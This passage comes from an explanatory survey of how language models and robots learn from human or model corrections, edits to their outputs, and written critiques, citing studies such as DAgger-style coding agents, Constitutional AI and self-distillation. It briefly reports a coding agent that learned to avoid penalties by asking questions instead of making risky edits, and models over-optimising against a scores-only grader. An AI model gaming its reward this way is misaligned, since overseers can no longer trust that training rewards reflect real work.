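This early study was small, with five people testing each task, and results varied widely between them. The scores were also a weak form of grading. A bad mark only removed a stretch of behaviour from the data, whereas a negative weight in reinforcement learning would make that behaviour less probable. Chisari and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Neither learned any of the tasks, but they had no demonstrations and received only a pass or fail at the end of each attempt. The study is good evidence that corrections beat filtering a robot's own behaviour, but much weaker evidence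 about how corrections compare with modern reinforcement learning that starts from a capable model.

More recent robot systems combine all these signals. The company Physical Intelligence described one in *π∗0.6* (2025). The system's training method, Recap, first trains a general-purpose robot model on existing data using reinforcement learning. For each new task, the model then learns from demonstrations, from its own attempts, and from corrections by people who take over remotely when it goes wrong.

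A robot trained simply to copy its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. Recap therefore estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and gives the model this estimate as an extra input during training. The model can then learn from a failed attempt while treating it as a failure. Corrections show the model how to recover from a mistake, while the outcomes of its attempts help it tell which of its own actions to keep. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. Those figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

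### Corrections for language-model agents

Language-model agents drift from their teachers too. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this in coding agents that other researchers had trained on a stronger model's runs. They turned each run's history into a list of numbers and compared the student's with the teacher's, turn by turn. The gap narrowed slightly over the first ten turns, widened sharply until about turn 30, and then kept growing.

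Their remedy is to have the student model start a task and the teacher model finish it. The teacher takes over at a random turn, no later than the 30th, without being told that another model took the earlier turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, then the teacher found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers discarded every run whose final code failed the tests, and trained the student only on the turns the teacher had written.

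This differs from DAgger, where the expert labels single actions and the learner may stay in control. States soon after the switch from student to teacher still reflect the student's behaviour, but later ones look increasingly like those in the teacher's own runs, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies. The advantage is that every run reaches an end that the tests can grade. The method uses these pass-or-fail scores to choose which corrections to train on.

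Lauffer and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests to check each solution. Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% before this training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete runs by the teacher. Training instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised the score to 39.0% with fewer runs in total, and adding about 1,000 more complete runs raised it to 40.0%. They report a relative improvement over ordinary copying of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the larger one.

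The choice of which turns and runs to train on can matter as much as the corrections. When the larger student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8%, losing nearly all the gain. Training it on complete runs of its own made it considerably worse, even though these were all successful. Some successful runs were also full of repetition, such as reading a file in small pieces dozens of times, and leaving these in lowered the score to 36.4%. Evidently, the final code can pass even when some of the turns before it aren't worth imitating.

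The comparison with other systems is less clear. An earlier 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, about the same as the best result from corrections.

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested a method closer to the original DAgger. At each turn of a coding task, a weighted coin toss determines whether the student or the teacher acts. Whichever one acts, the teacher records what it would do, and the student trains on all of these answers. The teacher takes most of the early turns, and the student gradually takes over. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a stronger 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, out of the 466 that ran on the researchers' system.

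| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, a lead of about 17 or 18 tasks in each case. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, the leads were only one and three tasks. The comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, is weaker because GRPO used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available.

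Li and colleagues also checked how closely the smaller student's choices matched the teacher's in states the student had reached. The match improved at first with supervised fine-tuning but got worse as training continued, while with DAgger-style training it improved early and stayed good. This supports covariate shift as the explanation, since a student that trains only on the teacher's runs gets better at situations it may never reach on its own.

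In both coding studies, the overseer was a stronger model. It could take over in the middle of a long run or, in Li and colleagues' study, write an answer for every turn of thousands of tasks. Few people could do this, and nobody could do it cheaply. The results show that corrections are valuable when a more capable model can supply them, which isn't the case when a person oversees an agent that codes better than they do.

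### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token the student writes, falls between correcting and grading. The score for a token x is

log π_teacher(x | s) − log π_student(x | s)

where s is everything before that token. The average of this score over the student's own writing, with the sign reversed, is the KL divergence from student to teacher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same quantity to keep a model close to its starting point. Thinking Machines points out that a developer can turn existing reinforcement learning code into on-policy distillation by changing one line, so that the teacher takes the place of the reference model.

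Each score is a grade in form, because it applies only to tokens the student wrote, but it reflects what the teacher would have done. For the sum 18 + 17, DAgger would train the student on the teacher's line, "1 + 1 + 1 = 3", whereas distillation can reward that line only if the student sometimes writes it.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning because it can introduce behaviour the student would never have tried. On long tasks, a weak student's early runs often go wrong quickly, leaving the teacher to grade the rest of a hopeless attempt. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' smaller student solved 13% of a 100-task subset with distillation and 20% with DAgger-style training. Distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies with closed models may not provide, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's text.

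When the teacher's probabilities are available, the method takes little computation, because the student writes the text and the larger teacher only has to process it once. The teacher can grade even an unfinished answer, since each token's score depends only on what comes before it. Thinking Machines cites the technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of models, in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Starting from the same model, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the computation. Only developers who already have a better model to use as the teacher can make this saving.

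Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment, starting with a model that scored 60% after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. Distillation raised the score to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%, because each further gain takes many more examples than the last. By that estimate, distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether the compute for producing the examples is counted. The estimate extends a trend line well beyond the data. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the training service it used for these experiments. It calls the teacher's signal "unhackable", but at best that means a student can't score well without producing outputs to which the teacher assigns high probability.

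Given Foster and colleagues' theory, it is puzzling that distillation beats copying so often, particularly when student and teacher share the same design and the student could in principle match the teacher exactly. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reason is noise. Suppose the teacher usually acts well but has a small chance of making a random slip at each step, and the student should learn the good behaviour without the slips. They prove that the number of demonstrations a copying student needs can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. The number grows only polynomially if the student queries the noisy teacher about states the student itself has reached.

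A rough calculation shows why a teacher's mistakes do so much damage to long demonstrations. If the teacher makes a mistake on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 has no mistakes. In the rest, the teacher has left the path it was supposed to demonstrate. A student that controls its own runs can stay on that path and ask the teacher about each step, and the mistakes in the teacher's answers don't change where the run goes next.

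Sriraman and colleagues compared their version of on-policy distillation with copying the teacher, using modular addition and school-level maths problems. They made the teacher noisier by corrupting its answers or by having it pick words more randomly. Their method did about as well as copying when the teacher was reliable, and much better when it was noisy.

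## What can be learned from a person's edits to a model's output?

People who use a model to write emails, medical notes or code often fix its output before they use it. They do this for their own benefit, so a company with a popular writing or coding tool collects many corrections without paying for them. It is harder to work out what each edit means.

### One email, three signals

Suppose a user asks a model to tell Sam that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The model drafts "Dear Sam, I hope you are well. The meeting is now on Thursday." The user changes this to "Hi Sam, the meeting is now on Thursday at 3."

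A developer can train the model to reproduce the edited email. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises −log π(y′ | x), where x is the request and y′ is the edited email. This makes "Hi" more probable, along with all the words the user left alone. The deleted sentence, "I hope you are well", doesn't appear in the loss, so it becomes less probable only because something else becomes more probable in its place.

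The edit also implies that the user prefers the edited email, y′, to the draft, y. Training on this pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly teaches the model not to write the deleted sentence. DPO assumes only that the edited email is better than the draft, so it is useful if the user was in a hurry and fixed just the worst parts.

Finally, the size of the edit serves as a score for the draft, where lower is better. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the user replaced one word, deleted five and added two, so the edit distance is 8. Misra and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the draft, here 13 words, which gives a score of 0.62. A developer can train a reward model on these scores and use it for reinforcement learning. The score doesn't show which words were at fault and is only a rough guide to how long the editing took.

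### When each signal works best

Misra and colleagues prove a result for each signal. They assume that the user has some ideal way of responding, π*, and that edits tend to move towards it:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user changes y into y′. If the ideal policy is nine times as likely to write the second email as the first, the user is nine times as likely to change the first into the second as the reverse. It isn't obvious that DPO still applies when the user writes one of the two outputs, since the model writes both in ordinary preference data. Misra and colleagues show that this assumption about edit probabilities still gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with a lower expected edit cost in place of a higher score.

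They also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the single best response. A thorough editor has a high γ. It follows that

distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

where the distance is 0 if two policies write the same things equally often and 1 if their outputs never overlap. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the edited texts are within 0.1 of the ideal. If γ is 0.1, the limit is 0.45. A model that copies edits learns to write like the edited texts, so it inherits whatever distance is left.

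The table shows how many edits are enough to bring the policy's expected cost within ε of the lowest possible, ignoring constants.

| Signal | Edits needed | Error that more edits can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Target to copy | log\|Π\| / ε² | Grows with (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal) |
| Preference | C × log\|Π\| / ε² | None |
| Cost | (log\|Π\| + K × d × log\|F\|) / ε² | None |

As before, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. C is large when the recorded drafts and edits cover few of the texts a trained policy might write. K is large when the ideal texts are rare among the drafts. |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, and d measures how complex they are.

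Copying the edited text therefore works well when editors get close to the ideal text. Preference training can use partial edits, but it needs examples that cover the kinds of text the model will write. If every recorded draft is a formal email, the data give little evidence about which of two casual emails is better. Learning to predict how much editing a draft will need is most efficient when the amount follows a simple rule, such as a fixed amount for each stock phrase.

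The assumption about γ is hard to take literally, because even a careful editor is very unlikely to arrive at one exact wording of a long email. As γ approaches zero, the limit on copying guarantees almost nothing. The results are more useful for predicting which signal will suit which kind of editor than for calculating how many edits a developer needs.

### A test with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues then tested copying and DPO, but left out cost learning because their version was too hard to implement. A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote summaries and emails, and another with 32 billion stood in for the human user. The simulated user edited each text to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief". The list depended on the kind of source document. The experiment used a thorough editor, which applied the whole list, and a partial editor, which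 applied a random part of it each time.

The researchers trained policies on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then ran each policy for 200 rounds with the thorough editor, regardless of which editor had supplied its training data. The table shows the mean edit cost, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
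|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for summaries partly fit the theory. Copying worked well when the edits were thorough but barely worked when they were partial. With partial edits, DPO did better than copying, though the copying result varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. For emails, DPO had the lowest cost with both editors, narrowly beating the combined loss when the edits were thorough.

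The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Part of the reason may be that policies trained with DPO, alone or with other methods, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the cost.

They combined the signals in two ways. One adds the copying loss, multiplied by a constant, to the DPO loss. This was by far the best method for summaries, but it barely helped with emails when the edits were partial. The other keeps all three trained policies and decides in each round which one should write the draft. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

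average cost so far − α × √(log t / N)

where t is the round, N is the number of times it has used that policy, and α sets how willing it is to try policies it has used less. This method was never the best, but it was never far behind. Its largest gap to the best method was 0.16, about the same as for the combined loss, compared with 0.58 for copying and 0.87 for DPO.

When a different model played the user in the test rounds, most of the pattern held, but DPO no longer won every email comparison. With thorough edits, the combined loss reduced the cost to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for DPO. Both simulated users were much more consistent than people are likely to be, because they checked every draft against a fixed list and did not become less careful over time.

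### When a slightly better answer is enough

The idea of learning from partial improvements is older than language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, give the example of a search engine whose user skips the first result and clicks on the second and fourth. A ranking with those two at the top would have been better, though probably not the best possible. They call a user's feedback α-informative if

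U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

where U is how useful a result is to the user, y is what the system offered, ȳ is the user's improvement and y* is the best possible result. If α is 0.1, the user closes at least a tenth of the gap.

Their algorithm gives each feature of an output a weight and offers the output with the highest total. After each improvement, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. If one feature counted stock phrases, the edit to Sam's email would lower its weight by 1. When the user's true utility is also a weighted sum of these features, the average shortfall from the best result over T rounds is at most

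2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R limits the size of the features and ‖w*‖ is the size of the user's true weights. The shortfall shrinks towards zero however small α is, but small improvements slow the learning down. If α falls from 1 to 0.1, the limit becomes ten times as high, and it takes 100 times as many rounds to make up for that.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the idea on records of 16 students using Google. Human assessors judged that moving the results a student clicked to the top made the ranking better for about 60% of the questions and worse for about 10%. This was true even for students who had received deliberately reordered results. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended the method to experts who can make only small, local improvements. They measured success by the expert's effort, much as later work uses edit cost.

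An edit can also suggest a more general preference. From the email to Sam, a model might infer that the user likes short, informal messages to colleagues. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write descriptions of such preferences. For each new request, their system finds the most similar earlier requests, merges the preferences it inferred from them, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then edits the draft substantially, the system infers a new description from the edit. The model itself doesn't change, so nobody has to train a separate copy for each user. Users can also read and correct the inferred preferences.

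Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, this lowered the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Because the preferences depended on the situation, summaries needed more editing when the system used one description for everything than if it had learned nothing. In a small check, three people edited outputs to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of the system's outputs unedited, compared with 77% when the model had been told the true preference.

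Developers also collect edits on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and then improved it, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to change. Some of the preference data therefore rank the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. The edited response gives the reward model an example better than either original, which is useful when both are poor.

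Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea with 16 people in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Each person supplied four emails written the way they wanted, and could start from GPT-4's drafts. They often changed nearly half of the draft, though it may still have influenced what they wrote. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer these emails to its own outputs, sampling new outputs as it improved. In blind comparisons with other methods, participants preferred this model's emails 68.8% of the time, while a model trained only to imitate the same emails won 55.5%.

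Sampling fresh outputs improved the results. In a separate test on other authors' writing, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers sampled the rejected outputs only once, at the start. An old log of drafts and edits has the same weakness because its drafts are also fixed.

### Edits by real users

Real users often know things the model doesn't. In the email to Sam, the user added "at 3", but the request never mentioned a time. A model that copies this edit may learn to make up meeting times. Treating the edit as a preference doesn't solve the problem, because the version with the time is still preferred. The edit cost also penalises the draft for omitting something the model couldn't have known.

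In medicine, people commonly make edits that the model's input doesn't support. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes that a model drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one such edit. The clinician may have learned something by examining the patient or speaking to a colleague. These edits are often right, but a model without that information can't learn to produce them honestly.

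The real notes were private, so Jeong and colleagues built a public test from hospital records. A model revised machine-written summaries of hospital stays to match clinicians' summaries. When three small models imitated the revised summaries, they included more of what a clinician would have included but also made more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

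The researchers then split each revision into separate changes, used a model to label each one, and undid the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement without a clear loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the original for nine. The filter makes mistakes, though. For one model's summaries, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether a change was supported. It agreed with experts only 52% of the time on whether a change reflected personal taste, which the experts often disagreed about themselves.

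Programmers' edits are plentiful, but records of them can leave out the intermediate steps. To build a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub first trained it on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. A pull request shows the code before and after the changes but few of the half-finished states in which the model has to act, a problem much like covariate shift, where the inputs in training differ from those in use.

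*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on 53,600 real edits, tested whether models could predict the final code from the original suggestion and the programmer's first edit to it. Training on real edits helped least when the programmer was changing what the code did. The study also found that programmers put little effort into fixing code that didn't do what they wanted, and discarded nearly a third of the suggestions. A log of edits therefore leaves out many of the worst outputs.

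Some companies train directly on what users do with an output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor uses accepted and rejected suggestions as feedback for reinforcement learning. For its coding agent, the company also uses people's later responses, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a test with live users, the newly trained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. At one point, however, the agent learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits. The gains are small, but unlike the results of the simulated studies, they come from people doing their own work.

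### What an unedited output shows

The three signals differ when a user leaves a draft unchanged. Copying makes the draft more probable, just as if the user had written it. The edit cost is zero, which is the best possible score. With DPO, the preferred and rejected texts are identical, so the two terms in the loss cancel and the model learns nothing.

Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that a system can easily detect results the user left unchanged and drop them. Gao and colleagues instead keep the preference used to produce the draft, reasoning that it seems to have worked. They don't prompt the model to explain the lack of edits, because it would infer that the user has no preferences.

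An unedited draft is good evidence of quality only if the user read it, could have spotted a fault, and would have bothered to fix it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the versions users saved. The share rose to 65.0% in "vibe coding", where users leave almost all the coding to the agent. The figures don't show how much of that rise came from agents doing better work and how much from users checking it less carefully.

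The timing of the check also matters, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports both how often users accept suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also counts dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones. These measures can give quite different results. In Google's tests of a customised coding model, described in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), users accepted about 4.5% more blocks of code, but the share of accepted code that remained in the final submission rose by 16.8%.

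Tracking edits for longer brings in changes unrelated to the quality of the original output, such as those made for a new feature. It can also be unclear who made an edit. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes 87.7% of later modifications to agent-written code to humans, but 83.7% if changes that list a coding agent as co-author are counted as agent edits.

Users who are unhappy with an output may complain instead of editing it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and repeats that they wanted only yes or no. The paper's method shows the model this complaint and measures how much less probable each word of the original reply becomes. Training then makes those words less probable even without the complaint. After training on 14,000 real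 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard test of reply quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

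## What does a written critique followed by a revision add?

A user who complains "I said yes or no only" has written a critique. The user points out what was wrong, and the model does the rewriting. Writing a critique is usually less work than editing the response, and an overseer can do it even when they couldn't write a good version themselves. A critique also gives the model more information than a bare "wrong".

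### From comment to training signal

Suppose a model answers 25 when asked to add 18 and 17, and the overseer comments that it didn't carry the ten. Given the question, its answer and the comment, the model revises the answer to 35. Its weights haven't changed yet, so without the comment it would probably answer 25 again.

A developer can now train the model to answer 35 when it sees only the original question. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses the model's second attempts to train it to make better first attempts. The developer can also train on the pair of answers, with 35 preferred to 25, or use the comment to train a grader to notice missed carries in other sums. The model can also grade each token of the original answer after reading the comment.

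All four turn the comment into something a training procedure can use. Feedback can enter the objective w × log π(a | s) only as a target action a or a weight w, so a critique such as a remark about carrying has to become a corrected target or a score before it changes the model. This conversion can lose some of what the overseer meant.

### Learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues ran an early test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). They wrote comments on a model's summaries of only 100 Reddit posts. The model produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a second program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Human evaluators preferred this model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised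 summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

A larger study the next year replaced the researchers' comments with those of paid annotators. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected three kinds of feedback on each of 5,000 posts. The annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The model wrote five revisions for each comment, and a language model judged which one followed the comment best.

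The researchers justify training on a single revision with an argument that resembles the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They would like to train on summaries drawn from a distribution proportional to exp(R(x, y) / β), where R measures quality, but nobody can sample from it directly. They sample revisions instead and weight each one by

exp(R(x, y) / β) / q(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the critique-and-revise process produces y. They then assume that q is the same for every revision and let β shrink towards zero, which puts all the weight on the best one. The assumption about q is convenient but hardly realistic, since a model finds some revisions far more probable than others.

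The table shows how often evaluators preferred each system's summary to the annotator's.

| System | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on those original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions, with a reward model picking the best of 64 outputs | 50.8% |

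These figures are lower than in the first study partly because the annotators wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had. The last figure comes from a separate evaluation.

Training on revisions worked at least as well as training on human summaries, even though the human summaries were generally better. The 2.4-point gap is too small to establish that revisions are better training data. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 already gave the revisions a higher probability, so they may have been easier to imitate. The larger gain came from combining revisions with the reward model in the last row, which was trained on preference labels. Using that reward model to select from 64 outputs of the original system also beat every fine-tuned model.

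The comments made a modest difference. When the model revised its summaries without comments, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. Comments raised this to 63.9%, and choosing among five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Choosing by similarity to the comment, as the first study did, was no better than chance with the annotators' more varied comments. The language-model judge's choice beat a random one 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time.

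### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced the human critic with a model. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and the model criticises its own answers according to them. Anthropic wanted to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful outputs.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked to find what is harmful in its reply, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then revises the reply to advise against the idea. The model critiques and revises its reply four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random.

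Bai and colleagues had a model critique and revise its answers to 182,831 prompts, most of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it wouldn't become useless. The fresh model learned from the critiques by copying the revisions they led to.

The second stage used grades. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. These AI preference labels and human labels for helpfulness were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Both stages used the same kind of written principle, first to revise answers into training targets and then to label preferences.

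People who compared the models in conversation judged the first-stage model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the second stage, which used grading, they judged it less harmful than either. The second stage accounts for much of the improvement, although it started with a model that the first stage had already moved towards acceptable answers.

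Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking the model to revise its answers directly. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept them anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The critiques probably didn't help large models because these models can already find harmful content when asked to remove it. A critique by the same model gives it no outside information, unlike a comment from a person who has spotted something the model missed.

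### Using critiques to train a grader

Ye and Benton use the critique to teach the grader instead. Their method is meant for tasks where an expert can judge the work well but has time to judge only a little of it, so a weak grader does the routine scoring and learns from the expert's assessments. In their story-writing experiment, a strong model took the place of the human expert.

In the story experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 as it learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research. For each output it assessed, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave the output a score out of 100. The weak grader was a copy of the model being trained.

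To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first had the expert grade everything, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved, and how many times fewer expert assessments it used.

| Weak grader | Stories | Research plans |
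|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on the expert's critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's assessments, smaller datasets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's assessments, larger datasets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

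Rubrics helped the grader judge stories but not research plans, which it graded about as well without them. For stories, updating the first rubric added little further benefit. Putting a few of the expert's assessments in the grader's prompt mostly didn't help, except when each story topic had its own examples.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch of examples. With too few, the story grader agreed with the expert less than before. The smallest successful version for stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps.

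These updates mattered because the model's writing changed during training. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, graders from the second and third rounds were good enough to achieve the full gain, but the first-round grader was not. It had seen only stories by the untrained model, so it faced a form of covariate shift when the model began to write differently.

The written comments also helped more than the scores. In one version, the weak grader read the expert's comments without the scores and wrote its own assessments. The researchers discarded any assessments that mentioned the comments and trained the grader on the rest. This worked as well as including the scores, so an expert who finds it hard to score a story might not have to.

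A grader trained only on the scores did much worse, even with as much data as the largest version of the grader trained with the expert's comments. The model began to over-optimise against the scores-only grader within 200 steps in every round. The test doesn't isolate the value of the comments, though, because part of the difference may come from how the graders work. The one trained with comments writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only grader outputs a number directly.

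Ye and Benton tested the score-only grader only on stories. They ran each method once or twice, on two tasks, with a model playing the expert, and acknowledge that its judgements are simpler than a real expert's. The simulated expert was also more capable than the model it supervised, so the results show how to make better use of scarce expertise, but not how to oversee a model that knows more than the expert.

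### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation, the fourth use of a critique, needs neither a revised answer nor a separate grader. The model plays two parts. The student sees only the question, while the teacher, usually the same model, also sees the comment. The teacher reads the student's answer and gives each token the weight

log π(token | question, comment, earlier tokens) − log π(token | question, earlier tokens)

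Suppose the student gave "= 2" a probability of 0.8 after "1 + 1". If the probability falls to 0.1 once the student has read that it forgot to carry the ten, the weight is log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has read the critique, instead of a stronger model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this formula in their method for turning users' complaints into training data. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative weights. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the weights stay close to zero. A developer can therefore train on ordinary conversations without first finding the messages that contain feedback, although selecting conversations with clear feedback gave better results.

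The researchers trained on logged replies from older OpenAI models, so the student may simply have learned to copy them. To check, they fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on the replies without the users' reactions. Its win rate halved to 18.9%. Self-distillation on the same conversations had raised the win rate, so the improvement evidently came from the reactions.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But this adaptability also makes the model easier to manipulate, since the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to teach the model something harmful.

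Some versions give the teacher a correct solution instead of a comment. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student wrote. Training can then raise the probability of "= 3" even if the student wrote "= 2", so the teacher provides a correction as well as a score. Matters of style produced larger differences than the mathematics did, so the researchers had to cap how much any one token could contribute.

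A critique that follows the student's own steps may avoid this problem. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and varied the feedback given to the teacher. With a reference solution, the teacher penalised tokens throughout the student's answer, even in correct steps, because the reference was worded differently. With a step-by-step critique, most of the penalty fell near the mistake. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward.

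The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best result from several points in training. Their critic, a larger model given the reference solution, also copied out the student's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones, which is closer to editing than commenting. When the critic only marked a step as correct without copying it, the teacher again penalised good steps.

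Similarly, in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a teacher that had read a critique reacted at the student's errors and gave more probability to phrases that begin a self-correction, while one that had read only the solution did not. Critiques written by the student provided most of the benefit of better-informed ones. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher was also trained to make better use of the critiques. With self-written critiques, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 78.1% on science questions, compared with 74.9% without that teacher training.

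A developer could instead have the teacher write a new answer and train the student on that. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this takes an extra round of writing and trains the student on a text the feedback doesn't describe. But a new answer can include a line of reasoning the student would never have started.

### When a revision falls short

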